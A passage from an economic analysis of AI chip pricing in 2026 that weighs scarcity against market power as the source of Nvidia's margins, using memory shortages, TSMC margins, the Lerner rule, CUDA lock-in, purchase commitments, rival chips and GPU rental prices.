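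All three big memory makers have sold their HBM output through 2026, and one of them, Micron, expected to meet only half to two thirds of demand for its memory. Samsung plans to raise its HBM capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, but IFP puts Samsung's share of the market at about 20%, so this expansion would raise total capacity by only about a tenth.

As the theory predicts, the memory makers have gained. Nishball and colleagues reported in May 2026 that memory prices had risen sixfold in a year, while TSMC and Nvidia had barely changed their prices. That figure covers memory in general, which has its own cycle of shortage and glut, so AI is probably not the only cause.

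Memory makers are still far from collecting the whole rent. Each extra dollar per gigabyte of HBM adds about $240 to the cost of a B200, so the HBM price would have to rise by roughly $100 to $140 per gigabyte to absorb everything Nvidia earns above production cost. The resulting price would be about eight to ten times Epoch AI's estimate of $14–17 per gigabyte. Nvidia buys more than two thirds of all HBM, which must help it resist such a price.

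TSMC's position is improving too. Its operating margin rose from 51% in the third quarter of 2025 to 58.7% a year later. TSMC attributed the increase in the second quarter of 2026 to lower costs and fuller factories, not higher prices. Nishball and colleagues think it could raise prices considerably and call its restraint a strategic error. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who heard TSMC assert its bargaining power more openly on the October call.

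Scarce memory also raises the cost to Nvidia of selling an older chip. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, uses the same memory stacks as the B200. IFP estimates that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s, or three quarters of a B200 for each H200. Nvidia earns $23,600 to $33,600 per B200, so it would lose $17,700 to $25,200 for each H200 it made. To cover that loss and the H200's production cost, which Epoch AI estimates at $3,480, Nvidia would need to charge about $21,000 to $29,000. Chinese buyers reportedly ordered H200s at around $27,000 each.

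If memory is the limit, most of the H200's price is a real cost to Nvidia, even though its accounts would show an 87% gross margin. Nvidia would have little reason to sell the chip for much less, however many rivals it had, as long as customers kept buying B200s at the same price.

### Power and data-centre space

Finished chips need data centres to run in. Nvidia's sales in the October quarter would fill about 4.6 gigawatts of new data centres if they were all Blackwell, or 2.9 gigawatts if they were all Rubin, based on the revenue per gigawatt that Nvidia gives for each generation. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, since Nvidia also sells gaming cards and other products.

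A shortage of power would affect chip prices differently from a shortage of packaging. In the worked example, suppose factories can make 6 million chips but data centres have power for only 4 million. A chip that can run is now worth $80,000, but if chipmakers compete, the surplus of 2 million chips pushes the purchase price down to $8,000. The owners of the powered sites collect the other $72,000. Chips become cheaper to buy but more expensive to rent, so performance per dollar, which uses the purchase price, would appear to improve even as computing became harder to get.

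A monopoly chip seller could instead charge site owners close to $80,000, because an empty site earns nothing. High chip prices therefore don't prove that power is plentiful.

TSMC has checked whether a shortage of power will limit its customers. On the October call, Wei said that TSMC had sent its own teams to inspect power supplies and construction at American data centres, and that the results were good. 박 adds that TSMC still expects demand to exceed supply after allowing for power and its customers' finances. TSMC would want investors to believe this, but it is spending over $60 billion this year on the assumption that it is true.

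### What rapid expansion costs

A fixed limit is a simplification, because companies can usually pay for a little more output. GATE represents this as a cost that rises with the speed of expansion. A small buyer can get a second H100 for the same price as the first, but if the whole world tries to buy much more computing power at once, the cost of each unit rises.

Let g be the computing power bought in a year as a share of what already exists. GATE's formula then multiplies the normal cost by

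((1 + ag)<sup>χ</sup> − 1) / (χag)

where a sets how strongly fast growth affects costs, and χ (the Greek letter chi) sets how steeply they climb. GATE uses values of χ above 2, because chip factories take so long to build and depend on specialised equipment. The table shows what the formula gives if a is 1 and χ is 3, values chosen only for illustration.

| Computing power bought in a year, as a share of the existing stock | Average cost, compared with normal | Cost of the last unit, compared with normal |
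|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
| 50% | 1.6 times | 2.3 times |
| 100% | 2.3 times | 4 times |
| 200% | 4.3 times | 9 times |

In a competitive market every buyer pays what the last unit costs, so the last column is the one comparable to a market price. On these assumptions, an industry that bought as much computing power in a year as it already had would pay four times the normal price for each unit, even if no seller had a monopoly.

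Some of the increase in spending pays for real work, such as converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm. The rest is rent for whoever already owns scarce capacity, and it uses up no labour or equipment. GATE counts the whole increase as a cost of expanding and deliberately leaves out the question of who has market power.

The multiplier depends on how fast the industry grows, not on its size. If computing power kept doubling every year, chips would stay expensive relative to their normal cost, but that ratio would not change, so performance per dollar could improve at its usual rate. When growth slowed, the multiplier would fall and buyers would get a one-time drop in price. Under GATE's assumptions, chips can therefore become much cheaper without any new competitor if demand growth slows.

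## How a dominant seller sets its price, and why it charges less than buyers would pay

A company with market power can choose its price, but it loses some sales whenever it raises the price. Economists measure this loss with the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%.

Suppose a company sells a million chips for $30,000 each, and each costs $7,500 to make. A 1% price increase brings in about $300 more per chip, or roughly $300 million. If the elasticity is 2, the company also loses 20,000 sales that would have earned $22,500 each, or $450 million, so it should have left the price alone. If the elasticity is 1, it loses only $225 million and should keep raising the price. The gain and the loss are equal when the elasticity is 1.33. The general form of this result is the Lerner rule, named after the economist Abba Lerner:

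(P − MC) / P = 1 / |ε|

Here P is the price, MC is the marginal cost and ε is the elasticity. Economists usually write the elasticity as a negative number, because sales fall when the price rises, so the bars around ε remove the minus sign.

If market power alone explained Nvidia's reported 74.8% gross margin for the October quarter, the elasticity would be about 1.3. The table applies the same rule to the other margins given earlier.

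| Seller or product | Margin | Elasticity implied by the Lerner rule |
|---|---|---|
| Goodyear | 15% | 6.7 |
| AMD, second quarter of 2026 | 54% | 1.9 |
| Nvidia, quarter to October 2026 | 74.8% | 1.3 |
| B200 module, on Epoch AI's cost estimate | 80% | 1.25 |
| H100 in 2023, on Raymond James's cost estimate | 87–89% | 1.1 |

At an elasticity of 1.3, a 10% price increase would reduce Nvidia's sales by about 12%. The same increase would reduce Goodyear's sales by nearly half, because drivers can easily buy another company's tyres.

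Gross margin only roughly approximates the margin in the rule, because the direct cost in company accounts is not the same as marginal cost. Miller (2024), in *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, reviews a well-known attempt by De Loecker and colleagues to get around this problem for all publicly traded American companies. They estimated that the revenue-weighted average ratio of price to marginal cost rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016, and they got similar results by dividing revenue by direct cost and multiplying by 0.85. That shortcut gives Nvidia a ratio of about 3.4. Miller points out that you can't tell from such a ratio whether a company has better products or weaker competitors.

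The rule can't identify scarcity either. In the demand example used earlier, a monopolist with capacity for only 6 million chips charges $70,000 for a chip that costs $8,000 to make, a margin of 89%. Applying the rule to that margin gives an elasticity of 1.1, but the true elasticity at that price is 2.3. The rule gives the right answer only if marginal cost includes the $32,000 that capacity for one more chip would be worth to the monopolist. So if part of Nvidia's margin comes from scarcity, its customers are more sensitive to price than an elasticity of 1.3 implies.

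Nvidia doesn't seem to charge the price that would earn it the most this quarter, although the analysis so far assumes that it does. In August, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), customers' forecasts pointed to sales doubling in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028, but the company expected to have supply for growth of only about 70%. Nvidia is therefore not fully using its market power. It could raise its price a little without losing sales, because another customer would take any chip that one declined.

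### What makes buyers slow to switch

The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* reports estimates that Nvidia's share of the GPUs used for AI is above 80%. According to the paper, AMD has had difficulty catching up because Nvidia started early, makes chips that perform well, and has CUDA.

CUDA is the software that Nvidia built around its chips. It includes tools that translate a program into instructions for the GPU, and libraries of ready-made routines that run fast on Nvidia hardware. Developers have used it for so long that it has in effect become the industry standard. A company that switches to another maker's chips may have to rewrite some of its programs, test them, and tune them until they run as fast as before.

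Much of the cost of moving software off CUDA is the same however many chips a company buys. If the move costs $50 million, it adds $100 per chip for a company that buys 500,000 chips and $10,000 per chip for one that buys 5,000. The smaller company would stay with Nvidia even if a rival's equally good chip were $9,000 cheaper. CUDA therefore gives Nvidia much less power over Google or Amazon than over a start-up.

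About half of Nvidia's data-centre business comes from customers other than the hyperscalers, the handful of companies with the largest clouds. These other customers include smaller cloud providers, ordinary companies and governments. Sales to them were $40 billion in the quarter to July 2026, up 25% from the quarter before, while sales to the hyperscalers grew by 13%. On the August call, Nvidia said the customers outside the hyperscalers had no interest in designing their own chips.

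Many of these customers want a complete system. Nvidia's main product for large data centres is now a rack of 72 GPUs joined by NVLink, its high-speed connection between chips. A large AI model is spread over many GPUs that constantly exchange results, so a slow connection leaves them idle. To replace Nvidia, a competitor has to match the chip, NVLink, the networking between racks and the software that runs the system. Hyperscalers have engineers who can build a system from several suppliers' parts, but most other buyers don't.

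Buyers also worry about whether a chip will stay useful. Nvidia's chips run nearly every kind of AI model in every major cloud, so an owner whose first customer leaves can rent them to someone else. That makes lenders more willing to finance them. Nvidia has an interest in advertising this advantage, but it also takes on some financial risk by guaranteeing some smaller cloud providers a minimum revenue on part of a new data centre. It told investors that this risk was limited because other customers could use the equipment.

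### Buying the inputs in advance

A rival with an equally good chip would still need memory, wafers and packaging to make it, and Nvidia has promised to buy huge amounts of them years in advance. According to TrendForce, Nvidia's supply and capacity commitments rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in the quarter to July 2026, largely because of memory. They reached $390 billion a quarter later (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*).

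For comparison, Nvidia's latest forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. At a gross margin of 72–73%, the direct cost of those sales would be around $200 billion. The commitments would cover nearly two years of these costs if all the money went toward parts.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* argues that these purchases effectively deny rivals enough production capacity, and that they are a source of Nvidia's dominance alongside its chips and software. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in an interview that the company had ordered memory early because it expected prices to soar, and that others should have done the same (Zafar, *NVIDIA CFO Teases Rivals Caught Off Guard by Memory Shortage*). Both accounts can be true, because a company that buys early to protect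 itself from a shortage also leaves less for everyone else.

Advance purchases can turn scarcity into market power, but they may not affect the price until later. In the demand example, a single seller would charge the same price as many competing sellers as long as factories can make only 6 million chips, so advance purchases affect only who collects the scarcity rent.

If capacity grows to 12 million chips, competing companies charge $40,000 per chip, but a single company that has booked all of that capacity can limit sales to 9.2 million and keep the price at $54,000. The company that bought ahead can therefore keep much of the price increase after the shortage ends.

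Purchase commitments favour buyers, however, because a company that must pay for parts whether or not it uses them saves nothing by leaving them unused. In the example, if the whole $8,000 cost of each chip is already committed, the monopolist does best by selling 10 million chips at $50,000. Large commitments make Nvidia less inclined to hold back output, and could force it to cut prices if demand fell. Tom's Hardware adds that Jensen Huang, who resigned as chief executive in November 2026, had apparently begun to question whether the purchasing strategy was sustainable.

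The commitments also pay for some new capacity. Nvidia has announced agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics that support extra production of substrates, the layered bases on which chips are mounted. A supplier is more willing to build a factory when a customer has promised to buy the output. So whether advance buying hurts rivals depends on how much of it adds to supply rather than claiming supply that would have existed anyway. Memory makers cannot add much supply before 2027, so most of the memory Nvidia has booked for the near future would probably have been made anyway.

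Nishball and colleagues argue that Nvidia would gladly pay TSMC more for wafers if the higher price shut out competitors with less money. They also think AI developers such as Anthropic have to buy Nvidia's chips partly because makers of alternative chips cannot get enough wafers and memory.

### Rival chips and the discounts they win

The biggest threat to Nvidia comes from its largest customers, which design their own AI chips. Google has TPUs, Amazon has Trainium, and Microsoft and Meta have designs too. Nishball and colleagues report that the newest TPU and Trainium chips have improved about as quickly as Nvidia's at running AI models.

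According to the OECD, companies have typically offered their custom chips only through their own clouds and designed them for particular uses. That limits competition, because customers who want to own the hardware or run it in another cloud can't choose these chips. Google has started to find a wider market for its chips, called TPUs. In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million of them, which showed that a leading AI developer could rely heavily on chips Nvidia didn't make.

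On the August call, an analyst noted that the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic were also designing chips, and that OpenAI had just claimed its chip, Jalapeño, was better than Blackwell. Huang replied that many such chips suit only one task in one cloud, whereas customers can use Nvidia's anywhere and for every stage of AI development.

Their orders suggest that these companies still need Nvidia. Amazon agreed to install another 2 million Nvidia GPUs between the summer of 2026 and the summer of 2028, despite having Trainium. OpenAI's existing and planned commitments total about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment. But during a shortage, such orders don't show that customers prefer Nvidia at its current price, because a company that wants as much computing power as it can get will buy from every supplier.

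A rival whose chips are sold out can't win many customers from Nvidia this year, even if its chips are better value, but it can still help a customer bargain over future purchases. In November 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could credibly threaten to use TPUs, even though it hadn't installed any. The saving came from Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, which would return part of the purchase money, rather than from a cut in the list price.

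By August 2026, Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI developers and was helping them borrow far more. Nvidia gets shares in return for its investments, and they could turn out to be worth more than it paid. Its support is a discount only to the extent that it pays more than the shares are worth or takes on risk without a proper fee. Outsiders can't easily measure either, so chip prices alone may not show the full effect of competition.

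AMD has made a similar concession more openly. When OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy 6 gigawatts of AMD's accelerators, AMD gave it part of its price cut in shares, granting it the right to buy up to 160 million of them for a cent each as the project met its targets.

Networking equipment provides clearer evidence that Nvidia charges less to buyers with alternatives. Nishball and colleagues surveyed cloud companies and found that one Nvidia network switch could cost a small cloud provider twice what it costs a hyperscaler. Hyperscalers have the skill to build networks from cheaper parts, so Nvidia presumably has to match the price of doing so. Paying 94% more for networking raises the cost of a complete system by only about 10%. Nvidia's GPU prices vary much less between customers.

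### What competition authorities have done

Several governments have looked into Nvidia's conduct. French officials searched its local offices in September 2023, and Reuters reported in July 2024 that the French competition authority was preparing charges. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Department of Justice had sent Nvidia a subpoena, but Nvidia denied receiving one. The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in December 2024. Around the same time, Reuters reported that EU officials were asking Nvidia's rivals and customers whether it bundled its products.

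China's market regulator went further, announcing in September 2025 that a preliminary investigation had found Nvidia in breach of the country's antimonopoly law. It said it would continue investigating. The case concerned conditions that China had attached to Nvidia's purchase of the networking company Mellanox, not the price of accelerators.

Nishball and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that antitrust scrutiny of Nvidia was increasing and suggested that this was one reason the company was restraining its prices.

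### How far Rubin was priced below its value

Their analysis of the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack with 72 of Nvidia's newest GPUs, compares the lowest rental price at which a cloud provider would find the rack worth buying with the highest price a user would have reason to pay.

Nishball and colleagues calculated the lower limit by assuming that cloud providers want the same return from Rubin as from the previous generation, about 15.6% a year on a five-year contract with 15% paid in advance. To earn that return after paying for the rack and its running costs, a provider would need to charge at least $4.92 per GPU per hour.

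The upper limit depends on what else the user could rent. The GB300, the most advanced Blackwell system, rented for about $0.70 an hour per petaFLOP/s (a thousand trillion operations per second) of 8-bit arithmetic on a five-year contract. The analysis rates each Rubin GPU at 17.5 petaFLOP/s, so the same computing power on GB300s would cost 17.5 × $0.70, or $12.25 an hour. Nobody would pay more than that for a Rubin GPU if GB300s were available and did the job equally well.

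At the minimum rent, computing power on Rubin would cost 60% less than on the GB300. Nishball and colleagues concluded that Nvidia could raise the system's price by about 40% and still leave users with an unusually large improvement. A rough calculation supports this. Even if the whole minimum rent rose by 40%, to $6.89, computing power would cost about $0.39 per petaFLOP/s per hour, or 44% less than on the GB300.

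The equipment's cost per watt also hardly changed. In the May analysis, a GB300 system costs $37.40 per watt and a Rubin system $38.10, although Rubin delivers more than twice the performance per watt. Nvidia's stated revenue per gigawatt is 60% higher for Rubin than for Blackwell, but the Rubin figure covers more products, so it doesn't show that the price of a comparable system rose that much.

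The upper limit of $12.25 per GPU-hour is less certain than the lower one. It assumes that GB300 rents stay the same after Nvidia has sold millions of Rubin GPUs, but the extra computing power would tend to lower those rents and so reduce what later buyers would pay for Rubin. The calculation also uses peak arithmetic speed, which matters less for tasks that spend much of their time waiting for memory. The market-clearing price must be below the upper limit, but the gap between $4.92 and $12.25 leaves plenty of room for an increase.

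Nvidia's forecast gives another estimate of the gap. If demand grows by 100% and supply by 70%, then at the prices they expect, buyers want about 1.18 times as much as Nvidia can deliver. The price increase needed to remove that excess depends on the elasticity of demand. It is about 13% at an elasticity of 1.3. If buyers respond less to price, with an elasticity of 0.5, it is about 38%, close to the SemiAnalysis figure.

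The excess may have shrunk a little since August, because Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75% in November (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). If demand still grew by 100%, the excess would be 14%, and the price increases needed to eliminate it would be about 11% and 31%. As with TSMC's wafers, customers may also have exaggerated their needs, although Huang insisted in August that demand without supply limits would be "a lot higher".

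### Why a seller might choose a low price and a queue

Nishball and colleagues offer several explanations for why Nvidia didn't charge more. One is that Nvidia underestimated how valuable AI computing had become, since it was used to customers paying less for each unit of computing power over time. That may have been true in the spring, but it is harder to believe of August, when Huang told investors that cloud providers' GPU rentals were "insanely profitable" and Nvidia still expected its gross margin to fall.

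Nvidia may charge less than buyers would pay because it fears antitrust action, but US law generally allows a company that gained its monopoly lawfully to charge a high price. The law focuses more on how a company keeps its rivals out. EU law does prohibit a dominant company from charging unfair prices, so holding the price down may reduce legal risk more there. But a lower price also creates a queue, and Nvidia then has to decide which customers get chips. That choice carries its own legal risk, especially if customers who also buy from rivals suspect that they wait longer. Nvidia has disclosed in its annual reports that regulators asked about its efforts to allocate supply.

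Economists offer better support for the explanation that sellers want to keep customers loyal. In 1986, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler asked members of the public about a hardware shop that raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm, and 82% thought it unfair. When a grocer raised the price of lettuce by exactly as much as the wholesale price had risen, 79% found it acceptable. Most people objected to a seller taking advantage of a shortage but accepted one passing on higher costs.

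Nvidia's customers are large companies, which may care less about fairness than shoppers do. But they buy from Nvidia every year and can remember how it treated them. If they react like the people in the survey, Nvidia has reason to hold its prices steady when demand surges and raise them when it can point to higher costs, which is roughly what it has done in 2026.

Gilbert and Klemperer's *An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (2000) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of fairness. It considers customers who must spend money they can't recover before they can use a seller's product. If the seller charged the product's full value whenever it was scarce, those customers would earn nothing on their investment, and fewer would invest. A seller can therefore gain by promising a moderate price, even if it sometimes has to ration.

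Cloud companies have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years before their AI chips arrive, and their engineers have to learn Nvidia's systems. If they expected Nvidia to take all the profit once the buildings were finished, they would build less or design their sites for another company's chips. By leaving them a good profit now, Nvidia encourages them to prepare for the chips it wants to sell in 2028.

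The last explanation is that a higher price would drive buyers to rivals. It is only partly convincing, because a shortage drives them away too. A customer who can't get a chip at $35,000 gains nothing from the low price and has a strong reason to buy from Google or AMD instead. At $45,000, that customer could at least buy one. Low prices keep customers loyal only if they receive chips, so the strategy works best if Nvidia gives priority to those most likely to leave.

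A company deciding whether to spend billions on its own chip also cares about what Nvidia will charge when the chip is ready, several years later, so today's price matters only as a sign of future prices. Nvidia's restraint on price has not stopped Google, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic from developing their own chips, though they might have ordered more of them if Nvidia had charged more.

Nishball and colleagues think TSMC avoids raising prices in good times so that customers stay with it in bad ones. A chip factory loses money when it stands idle, so steady orders may be worth more to TSMC than a few years of very high prices. TSMC has so little competition that it has less reason to fear losing customers, but it needs them to commit to designs years before its new factories open. Gilbert and Klemperer's explanation therefore seems to fit TSMC at least as well as it fits Nvidia.

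### Prices since May

Nvidia has since decided to charge more. In August 2026, server makers told some of Nvidia's biggest customers that system prices would rise by more than 15% in many cases, according to *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%* (Ford and King, 2026). The increase varies with the amount of memory and applies to systems shipped from early 2027, including Blackwell and Rubin. Microsoft, Google and Oracle are among the companies that buy from these server makers.

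Four days later, Nvidia confirmed that price increases would take effect in the quarter that begins in late January. Moriarty (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'rips the Band-Aid off'* that Huang described the accompanying cut in the company's margin forecast as a decision to "rip the band-aid off".

Nvidia may earn more from each system even at a lower margin. Suppose a system sells for $100 and has direct costs of $25. If the price rises to $115 and the margin falls to 72.5%, direct costs must have risen to about $32, and Nvidia's gross profit increases from $75 to about $83. The real figures will differ, since the reported 15% applies to complete servers and some of it may go to other companies, but an increase of that size could more than cover the extra memory.

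Ford and King take the increase as a sign of how much leverage the memory makers have, since even Nvidia could not hold its prices. In theory, though, if supply was fixed and Nvidia was already charging the market-clearing price, more expensive memory would have reduced its profit without raising its price, because the number of chips and the buyers would have stayed the same. Nvidia's ability to pass on the cost therefore suggests that it had been charging less than the market-clearing price. But demand was also growing, so the market-clearing price must have been rising too.

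The increase is a bit more than a third of the 40% that Nishball and colleagues thought possible in May. Nvidia still expects to be short of supply through January 2028, so it apparently doesn't intend the new prices to end the shortage.

Nvidia could raise the total bill further without changing the price of a GPU, so a comparison of GPU prices alone would miss the increase. In the GB300, the central processor's memory is soldered to the board. In Rubin, it comes in separate modules that plug into a socket, so Nvidia can charge for it separately. Nishball and colleagues expected these modules to cost Nvidia about $10 per gigabyte and thought it could reasonably charge $25, a 60% margin. They also thought regulators would object less to a high price for memory than for GPUs, where Nvidia is dominant.

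### Who receives the difference

When Nvidia charges less than the market-clearing price, the money it gives up goes to whoever gets the chips. The Rubin figures show how a cloud provider and an AI developer might split that money.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Cost per petaFLOP/s for an hour | Cloud provider's gain above the minimum rent | AI developer's saving compared with GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4.92 | $0.28 | $0 | $7.33 |
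| $8.00 | $0.46 | $3.08 | $4.25 |
| $9.63 | $0.55 | $4.71 | $2.62 |
| $12.25 | $0.70 | $7.33 | $0 |

At $8 an hour, the cloud provider would earn about 38% a year, more than twice its usual return. The total of $7.33 per GPU-hour comes to about $4.6 million for a rack of 72 GPUs in use all year. If Nvidia raised its system price by 40%, it would take at most $1.97 of the $7.33 and leave the rest for its customers.

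AI developers seem to have gained the most in early 2026. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% while its annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to more than $44 billion. Much of the margin increase came from better software and from customers choosing more expensive models, so only part of it came from Nvidia charging less than buyers would have paid. Cloud providers also gained, because rents rose for chips they already owned.

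Memory makers gained in a different way, by raising their own prices. Nvidia's restraint on pricing made that easier. If Nvidia had charged as much as its customers could pay, the queue for accelerators would have been shorter, and Nvidia would have wanted less memory.

Nvidia is recovering some of the money it gives up by charging less, in ways that don't appear in a chip's purchase price. It owns shares in the AI developers that benefit from its prices. When it guarantees a cloud provider's minimum revenue, it also receives part of any revenue above that minimum, so it earns more if rents rise. On the August call, Kress described this as getting "paid twice" and expected it to bring in billions of dollars over the medium to long term.

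The queue also delays any cut in Nvidia's price when new factories open. If buyers want 18% more accelerators than Nvidia can deliver, it could increase deliveries by 18% without cutting its price. Rents could start to fall sooner, because cloud providers would have more chips to offer.

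## Evidence that separates scarcity from market power

When supply catches up with demand, a scarcity rent should disappear because sellers with unsold chips will undercut one another, but a dominant seller's margin should mostly survive because its customers still have nowhere else to buy. The best evidence for distinguishing scarcity from market power therefore comes from periods when supply or demand changed a lot but the number of sellers didn't.

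Rents for existing accelerators are especially useful evidence because many cloud companies compete to rent them out. If rents jump after Nvidia has sold the chips, the cause must be the demand for chips and the number available, since Nvidia can't change the price the owner already paid.

### H100 rents and Nvidia's margin

Renting an H100 cost about $4.70 an hour in early 2023, and some customers paid more than $8, according to the 2024 essay *$2 H100s* by Eugene Cheah, who runs Featherless AI. By October 2024, the essay reported, the price was about $2. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that one-year contracts reached a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose almost 40% to $2.35 in March 2026. A separate index from the data company Silicon Data put the H100 at $3.08 an hour in late November 2026.

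| Date | H100 rent per hour | Nvidia's gross margin around that time | Nvidia's prices as a multiple of direct cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.70 to over $8 | 64.6% in the quarter to April, 76.0% in the quarter to January 2024 | 2.8, rising to 4.2 |
| October 2024 | About $2 | 74.6% | 3.9 |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | 73.4% | 3.8 |
| January 2026 | Just over $2 | 75.0% | 4.0 |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | 74.9% | 4.0 |
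| November 2026 | $3.08 | 74.8% | 4.0 |

The margins come from Nvidia (2024), Nvidia (2025), Nvidia (2026) and the October 2026 figure given earlier. The rents cover different kinds of contract, so the table shows the direction of change better than its size. Silicon Data's founder described the same turning point in theCUBE's interview *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, saying that rents for every chip fell in 2025 and that on-demand rents had risen by 15–20% so far in 2026.

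The table leaves out the quarter to April 2025, when Nvidia's margin dropped to 60.5%. The US government had restricted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge as a result. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 71%.

Chip rents fell by roughly two thirds between 2023 and October 2025. If Nvidia's prices had fallen that far from their January 2024 level, its margin would have dropped from 76% to about 30%. Instead, the margin peaked at 78.4% in the quarter to April 2024 and, apart from the H20 quarter, never went below 72.4%. The ratio of price to direct cost fell by 22% from peak to trough, and some of that probably reflects the high failure rate of early Blackwell packages. Lower rents did not force Nvidia to cut its prices much, which is what one would expect if Nvidia had market power.

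The rise in the margin during 2023 is harder to interpret, because either a shortage or a product without a good rival could have caused it. Nvidia's product mix also changed, as data-centre products grew from about 60% of revenue to 87% in the year to April 2024. But if everything else earned the 58% margin that S&P Global (2026) gives for Nvidia's gaming business in mid-2026, the data-centre margin must still have risen from about 69% to 81%.

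H100 rents are an unreliable guide to whether supply had loosened, because the H100 was an old product by 2025. VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 call with investors puts revenue from the H100's generation at about $2 billion, out of $57 billion for the whole company. Nvidia's margin depended mostly on Blackwell, and cloud providers had no Blackwell chips to spare. H100 rents may have fallen because Blackwell did the same work more cheaply, as most observers had expected. In that case, the chips that determined Nvidia's margin were scarce all along, and scarcity could have kept the margin high.

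On the same call, only weeks after H100 contract rents had reached their low, Nvidia said that cloud companies were fully using its older chips too. However, SemiAnalysis reports that cloud companies were then competing hard on price to keep their chips busy, so full use at $1.70 an hour mainly shows that the rent was low enough to attract customers.

Comparing Nvidia's margin with the increase in rents since then is less informative than it looks. If Nvidia's prices had risen by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, as H100 rents did, and its costs had stayed the same, its margin would have gone from 73.4% to about 81%, but it reached only 74.9%. However, someone who buys a chip is paying for several years of use. Suppose a chip earns the same rent each year for five years, and a shortage then raises the first year's rent by 38%. The value of the chip rises by less than 8%, and a seller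 who charged 8% more would have a margin of about 75.3%. A competitive market in which buyers expected the shortage to be brief would therefore also produce a nearly flat margin.

Nvidia's forecasts are better evidence of market power. In May 2024 it expected a margin in the mid-70s for the year. In November 2025, according to the financial site Alpha Spread, it aimed to hold its margin in the mid-70s for another year, even though memory and other parts were becoming more expensive. A company with many identical competitors can't choose its margin, but Nvidia chose a range in advance and, except in the H20 quarter, stayed within four points of 75% for almost three years, while rents steeply fell and then rose. A full order book must have helped, but this would be hard to do without some power over price.

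### What renters expected to pay

A forward curve shows what people expect, or have agreed, to pay for something at future dates. In November 2025, a forward curve for GPU rents implied that a B200 would rent for $3.91 an hour a year later. The actual rent was $7.21, 84% more.

SemiAnalysis traces the surge to AI agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, and to tools that generate images and video. Supply also grew more slowly than planned, because server makers raised their prices by much more than memory costs rose, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new installations. Unexpected demand and delayed supply create a scarcity rent, and no new monopoly appeared in the rental market that year.

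Most of this rent went to the companies that already owned chips. The difference between $7.21 and $3.91 comes to about $29,000 over a year of continuous use, almost as much as the $30,000 that Huang gave as the low end of a Blackwell chip's price. Some owners of H100s renewed contracts at the same rate as two or three years earlier, although a chip normally earns less each year as better ones arrive.

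Prices for contracts of different lengths show how long people think the shortage will last. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared cloud companies' yearly revenue per megawatt of computing equipment. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months brought in about $40 million. Recent three-year contracts at IREN, another cloud company, paid over $20 million, and five-year contracts paid between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. Building a megawatt of capacity costs $8.6–11.4 million a year, spread over five years.

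Suppose a cloud company expects to earn $40 million a year during the shortage and $10 million a year afterwards. It would accept a five-year contract at $18.7 million a year if it expected the shortage to last about a year and a half. At $13.45 million a year, the average at the cloud company Nscale, it would accept if it expected the shortage to last only about seven months. These estimates are probably too short, because long contracts also help cloud companies borrow, so they will accept a lower rent. Some of the contracts may also date from before the surge in rents. Expectations seem to have changed during the year. In April, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that long contracts weren't always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies were willing to pay extra to be sure of getting chips later.

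The same figures allow a rough comparison between the cloud companies' scarcity rent and Nvidia's profit. Huang said in October that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion to build, or $10 million per megawatt per year over five years. Nvidia says it can receive about $40 billion of that with Rubin. If it cut its prices to a third, which would have eliminated its operating profit in the October quarter, the gigawatt would cost about $27 billion less. Nvidia's profit therefore accounts for roughly $5 million of the yearly cost of a megawatt.

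| Contract | Yearly rent per megawatt | Nvidia's profit, included in the building cost | What the cloud company earns above building cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three to six months | $40 million | About $5 million | About $30 million |
| Five years, Nscale's average | $13.45 million | About $5 million | About $3.5 million |

Running costs still have to come out of the last column, but electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour would take only $0.7 million. The cloud company's scarcity rent is several times as large as Nvidia's profit in the short contract, but smaller than Nvidia's profit in the five-year contract. If the shortage ended and rental prices fell to the cost of building, the cloud companies would lose their extra income, but the cost of building would still include whatever Nvidia charged.

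### Falling rents in November 2026

Rents began to fall in the autumn of 2026. SpaceX, which rents out some of the Nvidia chips in its data centres, cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 per GPU-hour to $10–12, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Large customers such as Anthropic and Google were already paying about the lower price. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new customers from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, below the going rate of $6.53.

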